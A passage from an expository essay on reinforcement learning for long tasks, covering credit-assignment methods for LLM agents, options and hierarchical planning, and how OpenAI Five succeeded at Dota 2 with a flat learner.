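Other methods avoid the additional replays and learn more from ordinary training runs. The usual approach, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times. It makes every step more likely in runs that score above average and less likely in runs that score below average. It therefore penalizes good steps in failed runs and rewards useless steps in successful ones.

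Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the model's own sense of what leads to success. After a successful run, they show the model how it ended and measure how likely it would now be to take each action. In theory, the action's credit is multiplied by

ρ = P(action | situation, successful ending) / P(action | situation)

Suppose the task was to put a cooled pot on the stove. Someone who knows the ending would think it more likely that the agent had opened the fridge, so ρ is above 1 and that step gains credit. The step's probability without knowing the ending is hard to compute, so Tan and colleagues replace it with the average hindsight score across the run. Failed runs have a score of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by ρ, so this part of the method can't identify the step that ruined a failed run.

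Two other methods start by comparing runs that pass through the same situation and then take different actions. The results give some information about those actions, but they also depend on later steps. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent buying a pack of meat snacks correctly clicked on the flavour "three meat". The agent finished in 8 steps in one run, but wandered and took 23 in the other. An earlier method gave the same click a credit of 3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one.

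Wang and colleagues reduce such errors by multiplying the credit at each situation by the share of the variation in results that the choice of action explains:

w = variance between the actions' average results / total variance of results

For example, suppose eight runs reach the same page. Four click one button, and three of them succeed. Four click another, and one succeeds. The success rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so the variance between them is 0.0625. The total variance is 0.25, so w is 0.25 and the method keeps only a quarter of the credit. If all four runs with the first button had succeeded and all four with the second had failed, w would be 1. With this correction, the two identical clicks got credits of 1.07 and 0.35. The method does not remove every mistake. In a task that required cooling a pot, one lucky run still got a credit of 0.86 for washing it, down from 4.13.

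The third method uses surprise as a sign that a step matters. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which measures how improbable the model's words were at each step compared with the rest of the run. A step of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from comparisons at shared points and 25% from the result of the whole run, while a step twice as surprising as average gets all its credit from the comparisons. Surprise is only a rough guide, since an unusual phrase can be unimportant. But when the researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each run, success on a set of household tasks fell from 96.9% to 88.5%, so it evidently matters which steps get the weight.

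The table gives the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter model on two standard tests. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks of up to 50 steps, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| How the method divides credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among all steps (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| By hindsight | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| By the variation that the action explains | 97.7% | 82.4% |
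| By surprise | 98.2% | 83.6% |

These figures come from different research groups, so small differences between the rows mean little. Hindsight credit reached 96.9% on ALFWorld when Tan and colleagues also spread the credit over neighbouring steps. GACA's ALFWorld figure is the best point of a single training run. Even so, all three methods beat equal credit by a wide margin. Repeated practice is very effective when a learner can get it. On WebShop, two much larger models without such training, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.2, succeeded about 25% and 23% of the time.

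The amount of practice is large, however. GACA trained its smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 16 groups of 8 runs for each of 300 updates:

16 × 8 × 300 = 38,400 runs

At one task a day, that would take 105 years. The method of Wang and colleagues can calculate its weight only where at least two different actions have each been tried at least twice from the same situation. Measuring V takes even more work. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts for each failed run, or 15,576 in all. *Divergent Paths* (2026) aims to estimate an agent's chance of success from its progress so far and a small set of finished runs, but these have to be runs of the same task with known results.

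### Where nothing repeats

All these methods find decisive steps by letting the agent try again from the same place, or by comparing it with others that started there. An open-ended setting doesn't allow this because it has no fixed list of tasks, no resets, and no agreed score, and its conditions change.

Resetting to an earlier state is difficult even inside a computer. Shen and colleagues could exactly rebuild only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because some programs print values that differ each time. Nobody can rebuild the week in which a founder chose between two engineers, with the same candidates, investors and competitors. A later hiring decision may be similar enough to learn from, but the founder has to judge whether it is.

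The lack of an agreed score causes a problem earlier in the calculation, because the rule of 16 requires choosing an outcome to measure. The founder might choose survival after three years, profit, or whether she still enjoys going to work, and these can favour different candidates. Even in Levitt's experiment, where participants all rated their happiness from 1 to 10, the apparent benefit of a change depended on whether he asked after two months or six.

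Changing conditions limit the value of pooling results across copies. A thousand copies need about ten months to tell an option with a 50% success rate from one with a 60% rate, and longer if results are slow to arrive. If a new tool or a recession changes which option is better during that time, pooling the early and late trials mixes results from different conditions.

According to Elicit's essay, the inefficiency of reinforcement learning matters less where a perfect simulation is available, as in mathematics and programming puzzles. A system can repeat a rare decision in those fields as often as needed. A simulation of hiring would need a good model of how candidates, customers and investors behave, and its designers would have to build that model from the same sources people use when they can't repeat a decision.

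## Giving learning systems extended actions, or letting them find their own

Even with better ways of dividing credit, a flat learner still has to make thousands of small decisions. Giving it larger actions, such as "go to the doorway", reduces a long task to a few decisions. Researchers have had a precise theory of such actions since 1999, but they have lacked a reliable way for a machine to find useful ones by itself.

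### Options

Sutton and colleagues call an extended action an option and define it by three parts:

- the start set, which contains the states where the agent may choose the option
- the policy, which gives the probability of each primitive action while the option is running
- the stopping rule, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches

For example, the option "open the door" can start wherever there is a door. Its policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. The start set also saves work, because an option for docking a robot with its charger needs to cover only the places from which the robot can see the charger.

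A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step. An agent can therefore choose between single steps and long routines, and use one learning method for both.

Suppose an option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′. Its value is

Q(s, o) = average of [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) ]

The first terms are the rewards received while the option runs. The last is the value of the best option o′ available when it ends, discounted over all k steps. The average is over all possible outcomes, including different values of k. When k is always 1, the expression in brackets is the Q-learning target.

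The discount has to depend on k because options can last different numbers of steps. With γ = 0.9, an option that reaches a doorway in 7 steps keeps 48% of the doorway's value, while one that takes 20 steps keeps 12%.

Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses only among options, and lets each one finish, faces a semi-Markov decision process. When the agent chooses, the current state and the chosen option determine the probabilities of where and when the option will end, so the earlier history adds no information. Partway through an option, the state alone is not enough to predict what happens next. For example, a robot hand just above a cup may be about to close or open, depending on whether the robot is picking the cup up or putting it down.

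At each step, an agent can compare the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again, and switch if choosing again is better. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that interrupts its options this way does at least as well as one that always finishes them.

### Four rooms

In one example, a building has four rooms in a square, each 5 by 5 cells, with a one-cell doorway in the middle of each of the four inner walls. The agent starts in the outer corner of the top left room. The goal is the doorway between the two bottom rooms, 13 steps away: 7 steps to the doorway leading down and 6 more to the goal. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, and γ is 0.9.

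Suppose that a flat Q-learner walks the shortest route every time and replaces its old estimate completely at each update. The reward moves back one step per trip, so it takes 13 trips to reach the start, and each trip involves 13 updates:

13 × 13 = 169 updates

Now suppose the learner has two options in each room, one for walking to each doorway. On the first trip, the second option it takes gets a value of 0.9⁵ = 0.59. On the second trip, the first option it takes gets 0.9⁷ × 0.59 = 0.28. At two updates per trip, that is 4 updates. The flat learner reaches the same value for the start, 0.9¹² = 0.28.

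In Sutton and colleagues' version of the building, the agent slips in a wrong direction one time in three. They first tested planning, where the agent has a correct model and repeatedly sweeps through the cells, updating its estimate for each one. The area with correct values grew by one cell per sweep when the agent planned with single steps, but covered the whole building after two sweeps when it planned with doorway options. In tests of Q-learning, agents with options found the goal much sooner, even on their first trip. A random series of doorways takes an agent across the building, while random steps mostly keep it near where it started.

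A goal in the middle of a room is harder, because no doorway option ends there. If the goal is the centre of the bottom right room, 16 steps from the start, a planner with only single steps needs 16 sweeps. A planner with both single steps and doorway options needs 5: 3 to get from the goal to a doorway and 2 to cross the remaining rooms. A planner with only doorway options can't plan to stop at the goal, and in Sutton and colleagues' experiment such a learner did worst in the long run.

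### An upper level that sets subgoals

The building needs only eight options, so a designer can list them. A robot arm can aim for countless positions, too many for each to have its own option. A goal-directed hierarchy instead uses a single lower-level policy that takes the goal as an input. Klissarov and colleagues trace this design to the feudal reinforcement learning of Dayan and Hinton (1993), in which an upper level, the manager, sets subgoals and a lower level, the worker, determines how to reach them. The manager learns from the task's reward, and the worker learns from an internal reward for reaching the subgoal.

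In HIRO, a method from 2018, the manager's goal g is a change in the state, such as "3 metres north and 4 metres east". The worker's reward at each step is minus the distance between the state it was asked for and the state it reached:

reward = −‖s + g − s′‖

If the robot stays where it is, the reward is −5. The worker therefore gets feedback at every step, even if the task itself gives no reward until the end.

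Training both levels at once makes the manager's old experience misleading. Early on, a worker told to go to the kitchen may end up in the hall, so the manager learns that "kitchen" leads to the hall, which is wrong once the worker improves. HIRO deals with this by relabelling old records with different goals. The manager also still has to explore. If the task's reward is so rare that the manager learns nothing, its subgoals won't lead the worker anywhere useful.

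### What ready-made options cost

The doorway options worked well because their designer knew the building. Poorly chosen options can make learning slower than having none, as the routines for walking into corners did in the simulation by Solway and colleagues. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how well the agent finally performs, how much experience it needs, and how much computation it uses.

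They compare options, which are extended actions, to higher-level programming languages. Assembly language gives a programmer exact control over the machine, and with unlimited time it might produce the best program. Most programmers accept a slower program and use a higher-level language because they can finish sooner. Similarly, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn the motor commands. But if a door sticks and needs a push and a jiggle, the fixed skill may fail where a flat policy could have learned the movement.

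Options can save computation, because an agent that chooses one may not have to make another decision for many steps. But it may be slow to react if something changes during those steps. Options can also make planning take more computation, since each one is another choice to consider. Sutton and colleagues cite a study in which adding options slowed the planner when its initial estimates were too optimistic.

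Klissarov and colleagues warn that an agent that has to find its own options can use more experience in the search than a flat learner needs to solve the task. Suppose that finding the options takes a million steps and reduces the experience needed for each new task from 300,000 steps to 50,000. The agent then saves 250,000 steps per task, so it takes four tasks to make up for the search. For a single task, a flat learner would need less experience.

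### Bottlenecks

Option discovery is the problem of constructing an option's start set, policy and stopping rule without a designer. Many early methods looked for bottlenecks, such as doorways or a key needed to reach the rest of a game. The learner then gives itself a reward for reaching the bottleneck, trains a policy on that reward, and ends the option there.

Klissarov and colleagues describe several ways of finding bottlenecks. McGovern and Barto (2001) looked for states that appear often in successful attempts and rarely in failed ones. Others mapped which states lead to which and found the weakest connections between parts of the map. Still others ranked states by betweenness centrality, the measure that best predicted people's subgoals in Correa and colleagues' experiment.

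These options are useful for more than one task because doorways stay in place when the goal moves. But a method that compares successes with failures needs several successes before it can start, so it can't help the learner reach the first one. A map-based method has to record the states and the connections between them, which is feasible for a hundred cells but not for billions of arrangements of eight cubes.

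Skill chaining works backwards from the goal. The learner first acquires an option that reaches the goal from nearby, then an option that reaches the region where the first one works, and so on back to the start. In many abstract plans, a step can end where the next is unlikely to succeed. Skill chaining addresses this by training each option to end where the next is likely to work. But the learner has to reach the goal some other way before chaining can begin. Methods that reward skills for being different from one another need no goal, but their skills often cover only a small area.

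### Why learned options shrink to single steps

Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup tried to avoid choosing subgoals altogether. Their method, which they introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), learns the options' policies and stopping rules directly from the task's reward. It makes an action within an option more likely if it leads to a higher return. For the stopping rule, it compares the value of continuing with the present option to the value of choosing again:

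A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

If A is positive, the method makes stopping in that state less likely. If A is negative, it makes stopping more likely.

However, A is rarely positive. Suppose the present option is worth 0.80 and another is worth 0.81. An agent that always picks the best option can get 0.81 by choosing again, so A is −0.01 and the method makes stopping more likely. If the present option is the best, A is 0 and nothing changes. The method can therefore make stopping more likely but never less likely, and small errors in the estimates are enough to increase it. The same pressure is weaker for an agent that sometimes chooses at random.

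In practice, the options tend to shrink until each lasts one step, and the agent is back to choosing one action at a time. Sometimes one option instead runs for the whole task, so the agent no longer chooses between options. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that primitive actions alone can solve any Markov decision process, so optimizing only the return doesn't favor longer options. Options make learning and planning more efficient, but the return doesn't measure that.

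One remedy is a deliberation cost, a small number added to A. With a deliberation cost of 0.02, the option worth 0.80 has an adjusted A of +0.01, and the agent is more likely to continue with it. An alternative now has to be better by more than 0.02 to justify switching. The idea resembles the theory of Correa and colleagues, in which subgoals are worthwhile for people because planning takes effort. But someone has to choose the number for each task, and Klissarov and colleagues list a more general solution as an open problem.

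In the original experiments, the method's learned options often stopped at bottlenecks, though the learner was not programmed to look for them. The options also helped the learner adapt when the goal moved.

### Subgoals inside a world model

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, 2022) describes Director, a program that learns its subgoals inside a model of the world. The model compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how actions will change it. At fixed intervals, a manager picks a state as the next goal, and a worker learns to reach it. Both learn from sequences that the model predicts.

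The worker is rewarded only for matching the goal, so the task's reward can't collapse the hierarchy as it does in the option-critic method. The manager gets the task's reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The internal state has too many dimensions for the manager to search directly, so another network compresses it into a short code, and the manager chooses among codes. A state counts as unfamiliar if this network reconstructs it badly.

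Hafner tested Director on a simulated four-legged robot in 3D mazes. The robot saw the maze only through its own camera and was rewarded only at the end. Dreamer, a flat learner with a similar world model, reached the goal in the smallest maze but failed to explore the larger ones. Plan2Explore, a flat learner with its own exploration bonus, made jerky movements that flipped the robot onto its back. Of the three, only Director reliably found the goal in the larger mazes. When Hafner turned Director's subgoals back into images, they showed walls of different colours, which the manager used as landmarks.

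These were strong results for 2022, though they come from comparisons of whole programs and so don't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. Separating the levels hurt performance on standard tasks with frequent rewards, where Director fully matched Dreamer only when the worker also received the task's reward.

### Subgoals in a network that predicts the next action

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for extended actions in networks that had not been trained to have them. They trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, to predict an agent's next action and what it would see next, using recordings of agents moving around simulated worlds. The recordings included no rewards or information about the agents' goals.

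In the first world, an agent on a 7 by 7 grid had to step on coloured squares in a set order, and stepping on a wrong colour ended the attempt. The eight colours formed four fixed pairs, and each training task was a series of three pairs. In the second world, a four-legged robot had up to 500 time steps to visit coloured areas, moving by setting the forces on its eight joints.

The test tasks were longer. The grid task had six pairs, and the recorded agents had never gone from any of these pairs to the next in the required order. The robot had to visit all four colours in an order where each move between colours was new.

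The researchers first checked whether the networks represented subgoals. A simple classifier could partly tell an agent's current subgoal from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The classifier did better as the agent's movements made its aim clearer. For each subgoal, the researchers then trained a small adjustment to the activations halfway through the network. When they switched on these adjustments in the right order, the network solved the new tasks at a high rate without retraining.

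This used the correct subgoals as labels. To do without them, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find the adjustments from recordings alone. At each time step, it proposes a code z̃ for an adjustment and sets a switch β between 0 and 1:

z = β × z̃ + (1 − β) × previous z

When β is near 0, the previous code stays in force, and as β approaches 1, the new code replaces it, so β works like an option's stopping rule. The metacontroller learned to improve the first network's predictions while putting as little information as possible into its codes. During this training it could see the whole recording, because an agent's first few steps rarely show where it is going. It learned to switch codes almost exactly when an agent moved on to its next subgoal, although training did not penalize switching.

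The first network had to stay fixed during this stage. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again. This collapse resembles the one in which a single option takes over the whole task.

Finally, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the codes. A new policy picks a code, the fixed network turns it into actions, and the policy picks again when the switch fires. The only reward was for completing the whole sequence. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the sequence model itself. That model had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a test sequence on each attempt, so fine-tuning had almost no successes to learn from. The model repeated familiar series of movements but did not combine them in new orders.

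A rough calculation shows how much the codes could help. If each code reliably carried the agent through one of the four pairs, a random series of six codes would be correct once in

4⁶ = 4,096 attempts

which is about 240 times as often as one in a million. Learning with codes reached a high success rate in both worlds, while ordinary fine-tuning and the other comparison methods failed to learn within a million attempts.

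One failed version of the metacontroller had to choose a new code at every time step. It succeeded fairly often at first but did not improve. Varying the codes had evidently helped with exploration, but the learner still had to divide the credit for each success among a very large number of decisions. Solving that credit problem required long-lasting codes.

The conditions favoured the method, because Kobayashi and colleagues had built the tasks out of subgoals and the recorded agents pursued them one at a time. The metacontroller also needed cleaner recordings than the first network did. Individual codes were unreliable. When the researchers inserted the code for a particular colour partway through the robot's walk, the robot reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. They advise caution because the setting was so controlled, and leave larger models to future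 work.

The subgoals also came from the recorded agents, so the method would not pass Javed's test of forming new abstractions from its own experience.

### When a search picks the subgoals

A planner with a good lower level can still fail if its subgoals are bad. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) found this in *Mind the Gap* when they added an upper level to LeWorldModel, a small world model that predicts how actions change a compressed version of a camera image. The original, flat planner samples hundreds of short action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps those that end nearest to a picture of the goal, and samples more like them.

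Caselli and colleagues did not change this planner. Their upper level followed the design in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*. One new network compresses up to 15 consecutive actions into 32 numbers, called a macro-action, and another predicts the state the macro-action leads to. The upper level searches for a series of macro-actions that ends near the goal and passes the first predicted state to the lower level as a subgoal.

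In the main test, the program had to push a block until the scene matched a picture taken 25, 50 or 75 time steps later in a recorded demonstration. The table gives success rates.

| | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat planner | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels, free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Two levels, search near recorded macro-actions | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
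| The same, with all subgoals chosen at the start | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

With a free search, the hierarchy did worse than the flat planner at every distance. To find out why, the researchers replaced its subgoals with states from the demonstration, which raised success at 50 steps from 38.7% to 73.3%. The lower level could therefore reach good subgoals when it was given them.

The upper level's predictions were also fairly accurate for macro-actions from the recordings. In a two-stage forecast, the error was 0.081 for the first subgoal and 0.216 for the second. For macro-actions that the search chose, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. These macro-actions seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but pass through a state far from the real route.

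A search that keeps the candidates its model scores highest tends to keep those the model overrates, much as Q-learning tends to favor actions whose values it has overestimated. The result is the same kind of failure as the plan to pick up a plate that the robot cannot grasp, except that it comes from a learned model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a subgoal that the agent cannot carry out "a model-induced fiction".

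Caselli and colleagues addressed this by searching only among small variations on macro-actions from the recordings. The hierarchy then beat the flat planner at 75 steps but not at 50. At 50 steps, it won only when it also chose all its subgoals at the start and kept to them. Doing so made it worse at 75 steps, probably because a longer forecast is less reliable and the program could no longer correct it. The researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the best, so all the figures are somewhat too favorable.

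Hierarchy did better in other tests. On a task with a cube, the flat planner succeeded 53.3% of the time at 75 steps, while a two-level planner succeeded 66.7% of the time, even with a free search. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports gains of up to 44 percentage points with other world models, and up to three times less computation for planning. Caselli and colleagues note that one of those models was much larger than theirs, and they don't present their result as a general limit on hierarchy.

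*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) builds the restriction into the search. Its upper level generates subgoals with a diffusion model, a type of network that turns random noise into realistic outputs. The planner searches over the noise, so its candidates resemble states that the agent can reach. In tests, the method did significantly better than the earlier ones, but it takes longer to choose an action than a policy that responds directly. The computation needed for planning doesn't grow with the length of the route, but it grows with the number of variables needed to describe the situation, and a kitchen needs many more of them than a block on a table.

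## Flat learning that succeeded at long tasks

Premise 3 of the argument is a general claim that flat trial and error fails at long tasks, so a clear success counts against it. The best-known candidate is OpenAI Five, which used a flat method and beat the world champions at a video game in 2019. Such a success is mathematically possible, because a flat policy can be as good as any hierarchical one.

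### A step-by-step policy is enough

Suppose a commuter has the best possible plan for getting to work, with as many levels as she likes. In a Markov decision process, her best course from any state doesn't depend on how she got there. She could therefore write down, for every state, the first small action of the best plan from that state, and then follow the list one action at a time. She would do exactly as well as with the plan. The value of a state under the best policy is

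V(s) = max over a of the average of [ r + γV(s′) ]

and her list gives, for each state, an action that reaches the maximum. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, conclude that when an agent can see the whole state, hierarchy does not let it represent any better behaviour than a flat policy can.

An agent that sees only part of the state also needs memory. A driver who passed a diversion sign a minute ago has to remember it, but she can still choose one small action at a time, based on everything she has seen so far.

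Hierarchy can therefore help only with finding a good policy or computing what to do. Most of the benefits that Klissarov and colleagues list are of this kind: better exploration, easier credit assignment, transfer to new tasks, and planning. They add that people may find a hierarchical agent easier to understand.

Hierarchy can also have a lasting cost. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, restate a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric about a learner that chooses only among options:

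total regret = regret from learning to choose options + T × (V* − V*ₒ)

Here T is the number of single steps, V* is the best reward per step that any policy can earn, and V*ₒ is the best that the options allow. Suppose a flat learner loses 50,000 points while it learns. A learner with options loses only 1,000, but its options are slightly suboptimal, so it also loses 0.01 points on every step. The learner with options is ahead for the first 4.9 million steps and behind after that. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide this kind of loss into two parts, because an agent that must finish each subtask both acts less well and learns a worse policy.

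None of this refutes premise 3, which is about how much experience a learner needs. The commuter's list exists, but a learner still needs experience to find out what belongs on it.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a building in the other team's base. Games last about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so a game took

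45 × 60 × 30 / 4 ≈ 20,000 decisions

compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Much of the map was hidden, and each hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions at a typical step.

In June 2018, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five had started to beat amateur teams (OpenAI, 2018). It wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed that long horizons would require new advances such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. OpenAI Five did not use hierarchical reinforcement learning. It began with random behaviour and improved by playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. Its training method, PPO, adjusts the policy directly and was already a standard tool.

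The team did have to increase the weight the program gave to distant rewards. At the start of that training run the discount factor was 0.998, so a tower that fell 20 minutes (9,000 steps) later counted for about 15 billionths of its value. The team raised the factor to 0.9997, at which the same tower counted for 7% of its value, and the final version used about 0.99984, at which it counted for 24%.

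OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018. The team then trained it for longer, with eight times as much computation, and it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on April 13, 2019. It had played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months, or roughly 500 million games. OpenAI (2019) repeated that the team had expected to need ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, but said "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale."

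Two wins against one team are a small sample, so OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Only 29 teams beat it, though 3,140 of its wins came from opponents who abandoned the game.

Berner and colleagues also tested whether the program could learn from distant consequences. They took a version trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training it with longer ones. The horizon is the number of seconds in a step divided by 1 − γ. The program kept improving up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, or thousands of steps. It added up actual rewards over only about 20 steps and relied on its own estimates of later rewards. Chains of such estimates misled flat learners in the locks and robot tasks of Park and colleagues,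 but those learners trained on fixed recordings, while OpenAI Five constantly played new games.

### What people built into it

The reward did not come only at the end. Team members who knew the game wrote a list of things worth points, most of which players already use to judge how they are doing. For example:

| Event | Points for each hero |
|---|---|
| The team wins the game | 5 |
| The team destroys a barracks | 6 |
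| The team destroys an outermost tower | 2.25 |
| The hero gains 100 gold | 0.6 |
| The hero dies | −1 |

Every reward except the one for winning was multiplied by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so a barracks was worth only about 0.8 points at minute 40. This kept the late game, when heroes are strong and everything happens faster, from dominating the training. No one instructed the program to attack towers, but the points marked them as a subgoal.

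To see how much the points mattered, Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the program was rewarded only for winning. It still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but needed far more experience. On a rating scale where a lead of 8.3 means winning about 80% of the time, it reached 155, against 100 for the hand-written program and about 200 for the main run early in its training. This may be the best evidence in the project against premise 3, since the experiment combined a flat learner, games of many thousands of steps and a single score at the end, although the program fell well short of professional play.

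People also scripted some of the long-term decisions. Fixed schedules determined which items each hero bought, the order it bought them in, and which abilities it improved. When people play, choosing what to save up for is one of the decisions whose benefits take longest to appear. The program also played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

Most actions in Dota matter little, but a hero that teleports across the map at the right time can change the game. Heroes teleport so rarely that the learning signal for where to teleport would have been lost among the signals for ordinary spells. The engineers therefore designed a separate network output by hand for choosing the destination. They also found that the program, when given a new action, sometimes quickly learned never to use it, and so missed the few situations where it helped.

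Finally, the primitive actions were fairly abstract. The program chose commands such as "attack this unit" or "move to this spot", and the game handled the hero's leg movements. A decision every 0.13 seconds still divides a 45-minute game very finely, but these commands are much coarser than controlling the 640 muscles in Russell's example.

### Looking for plans inside the network

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, asked what had taken the place of an explicit hierarchy. Each hero's network had a memory, a list of numbers it updated at every step. The researchers trained small networks, called decoders, to predict future events from these numbers alone. The events included the hero reaching a part of the map, and the team destroying a building or losing one of its own.

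The decoders could often predict attacks on buildings 30 to 90 seconds, or 225 to 675 decisions, ahead. They did better with memories from later in training. In the first game against OG, a decoder predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, the decoder predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, but stopped when an enemy hero came to defend. Another decoder predicted the death of a hero who narrowly escaped.

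Raiman and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the program planned its objectives. The results do show that its memory contained information about what would happen next, but that information could have been a forecast rather than a plan. A spectator who sees five heroes walking toward a tower can also predict the attack. The decoders also predicted the enemy's successes, which the program did not choose. A comparison with decoders that saw only the visible game would have helped, as would changing the memory to see whether the team went somewhere else. Kobayashi and colleagues later made that kind of change in their sequence models, and the simulated agents' behaviour changed accordingly.

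Any plans the memory held covered only about a minute of a 45-minute game. That counts as temporal abstraction, but it is closer to planning a walk to the station than to planning a PhD.

Raiman and colleagues point out that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, worked with primitive actions, as OpenAI Five did. AlphaStar had a different kind of help, since its training used statistics from human games for decisions such as what to build first.

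### Why hierarchy helps when it does

If flat learners can do so well, it is natural to ask why hierarchical ones often beat them in experiments. Nachum and colleagues studied four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside, or push a small block to a target. Hierarchical learners, including HIRO, did well on these tasks, and flat ones made almost no progress. The researchers considered four possible reasons:

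- Longer actions make the task shorter for the upper level, so rewards spread back faster.
- Longer actions make exploration reach further.
- Meaningful actions, such as "go 3 metres north", are easier to learn about than forces on the joints.
- Meaningful actions are better to explore with.

A simple case illustrates the second reason. A robot that steps left or right at random 100 times typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started. If it instead chooses a direction only once every 10 steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away.

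To test whether hierarchy helped with exploration or made learning itself easier, Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow agent", an ordinary flat learner, alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow agent took 70% of its training data from its own attempts and 30% from those of the hierarchical agent. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, which suggests that hierarchy helped mostly with exploration. The shadow agent also had to add up three steps of actual rewards before using an estimate of future rewards. A flat learner with this change but without the hierarchical agent's data made almost no progress.

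The researchers then built two explorers without an upper level. One switched at random between a policy that pursued the task and one that walked to random places. The other switched at random among five policies that all pursued the task. Each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration, and that using meaningful actions in training made a negligible difference.

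This finding both supports and weakens premise 3. The final policies were flat, but exploration worked best when the agent kept to one behaviour for several steps. Temporal abstraction was therefore still useful, but only during exploration. A learner that varied each small action separately still failed. Nachum and colleagues also caution that they tested only a few designs and tasks, and did not test whether hierarchy helps a learner move from one task to another.

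Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, had reached a similar conclusion eleven years earlier, using a version of the four-room building. One learner used its stored experience to build options for walking to the doorways. Another replayed the same experience to improve its estimates and improved equally fast. A learner that had perfect doorway options from the start did worse than one with none. The goal was near a corner, and whenever the learner tried an option at random, it walked back to a doorway at least five steps away. Options helped when the researchers made them unavailable in the goal's room. Jong and colleagues concluded that options help mainly by steering or limiting exploration.

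The same explanation has held up at a much larger scale. Matthews and colleagues trained programs for 40 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game that takes a successful human player between 10,000 and 100,000 turns. Their hierarchical program has an upper level that sets how much to value each of five things, such as seeing new parts of the map, finding food or going back up a floor, for up to 128 steps at a time. It overtook the flat learner after about 5 billion steps and finished ahead. The flat learner without extra rewards mostly kept going down, so it missed a branch of the dungeon that players enter by a staircase leading up.

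Matthews and colleagues then varied how far ahead the upper level looked. Shortening its view made little difference, though it should have hurt badly if the upper level's advantage came from long-term reasoning. With a discount factor close to 0.99, or about 100 steps ahead, the upper level still did better than a flat learner looking 2,000 steps ahead. The researchers suggest that the gain came from exploration, and they note that flat methods are still "overwhelmingly the tool of choice" when a program learns from its own fresh attempts. Neither kind of program finished the game, which only people had done at the time of publication.

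Flat methods can still fail at long tasks when they don't need to explore. In Park and colleagues' task with eight cubes, recorded data removed the need to explore, but of the methods they tried, only those with subgoals made any progress.

### What the game supplied

Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for other contests between two teams, as long as engineers could simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of the game at once. Few real tasks meet that condition. The table compares Dota 2 with two examples from earlier sections.

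| In Dota 2 | Driving to work | Founding a company |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator is the game itself | Simulators handle the car well, other drivers less well | No good simulator |
| Every game starts afresh | Each trip does too, unless there is a crash | Nothing resets |
| Points arrive every few seconds | Possible, for progress and safe distances | Monthly figures, which can mislead |
| 45,000 years of practice | Only in simulation | A few attempts in a lifetime |
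| An opponent that improves at the same rate | No equivalent | Competitors who may start out far stronger |

Centuries of practice are the hardest of these to replace. A thousand robots working day and night would need 45 years to collect as much experience. But when Berner and colleagues trained a second version from scratch with the final settings, it used about a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against the original. If the experience needed also fell to a fifth, the robots would need nine years.

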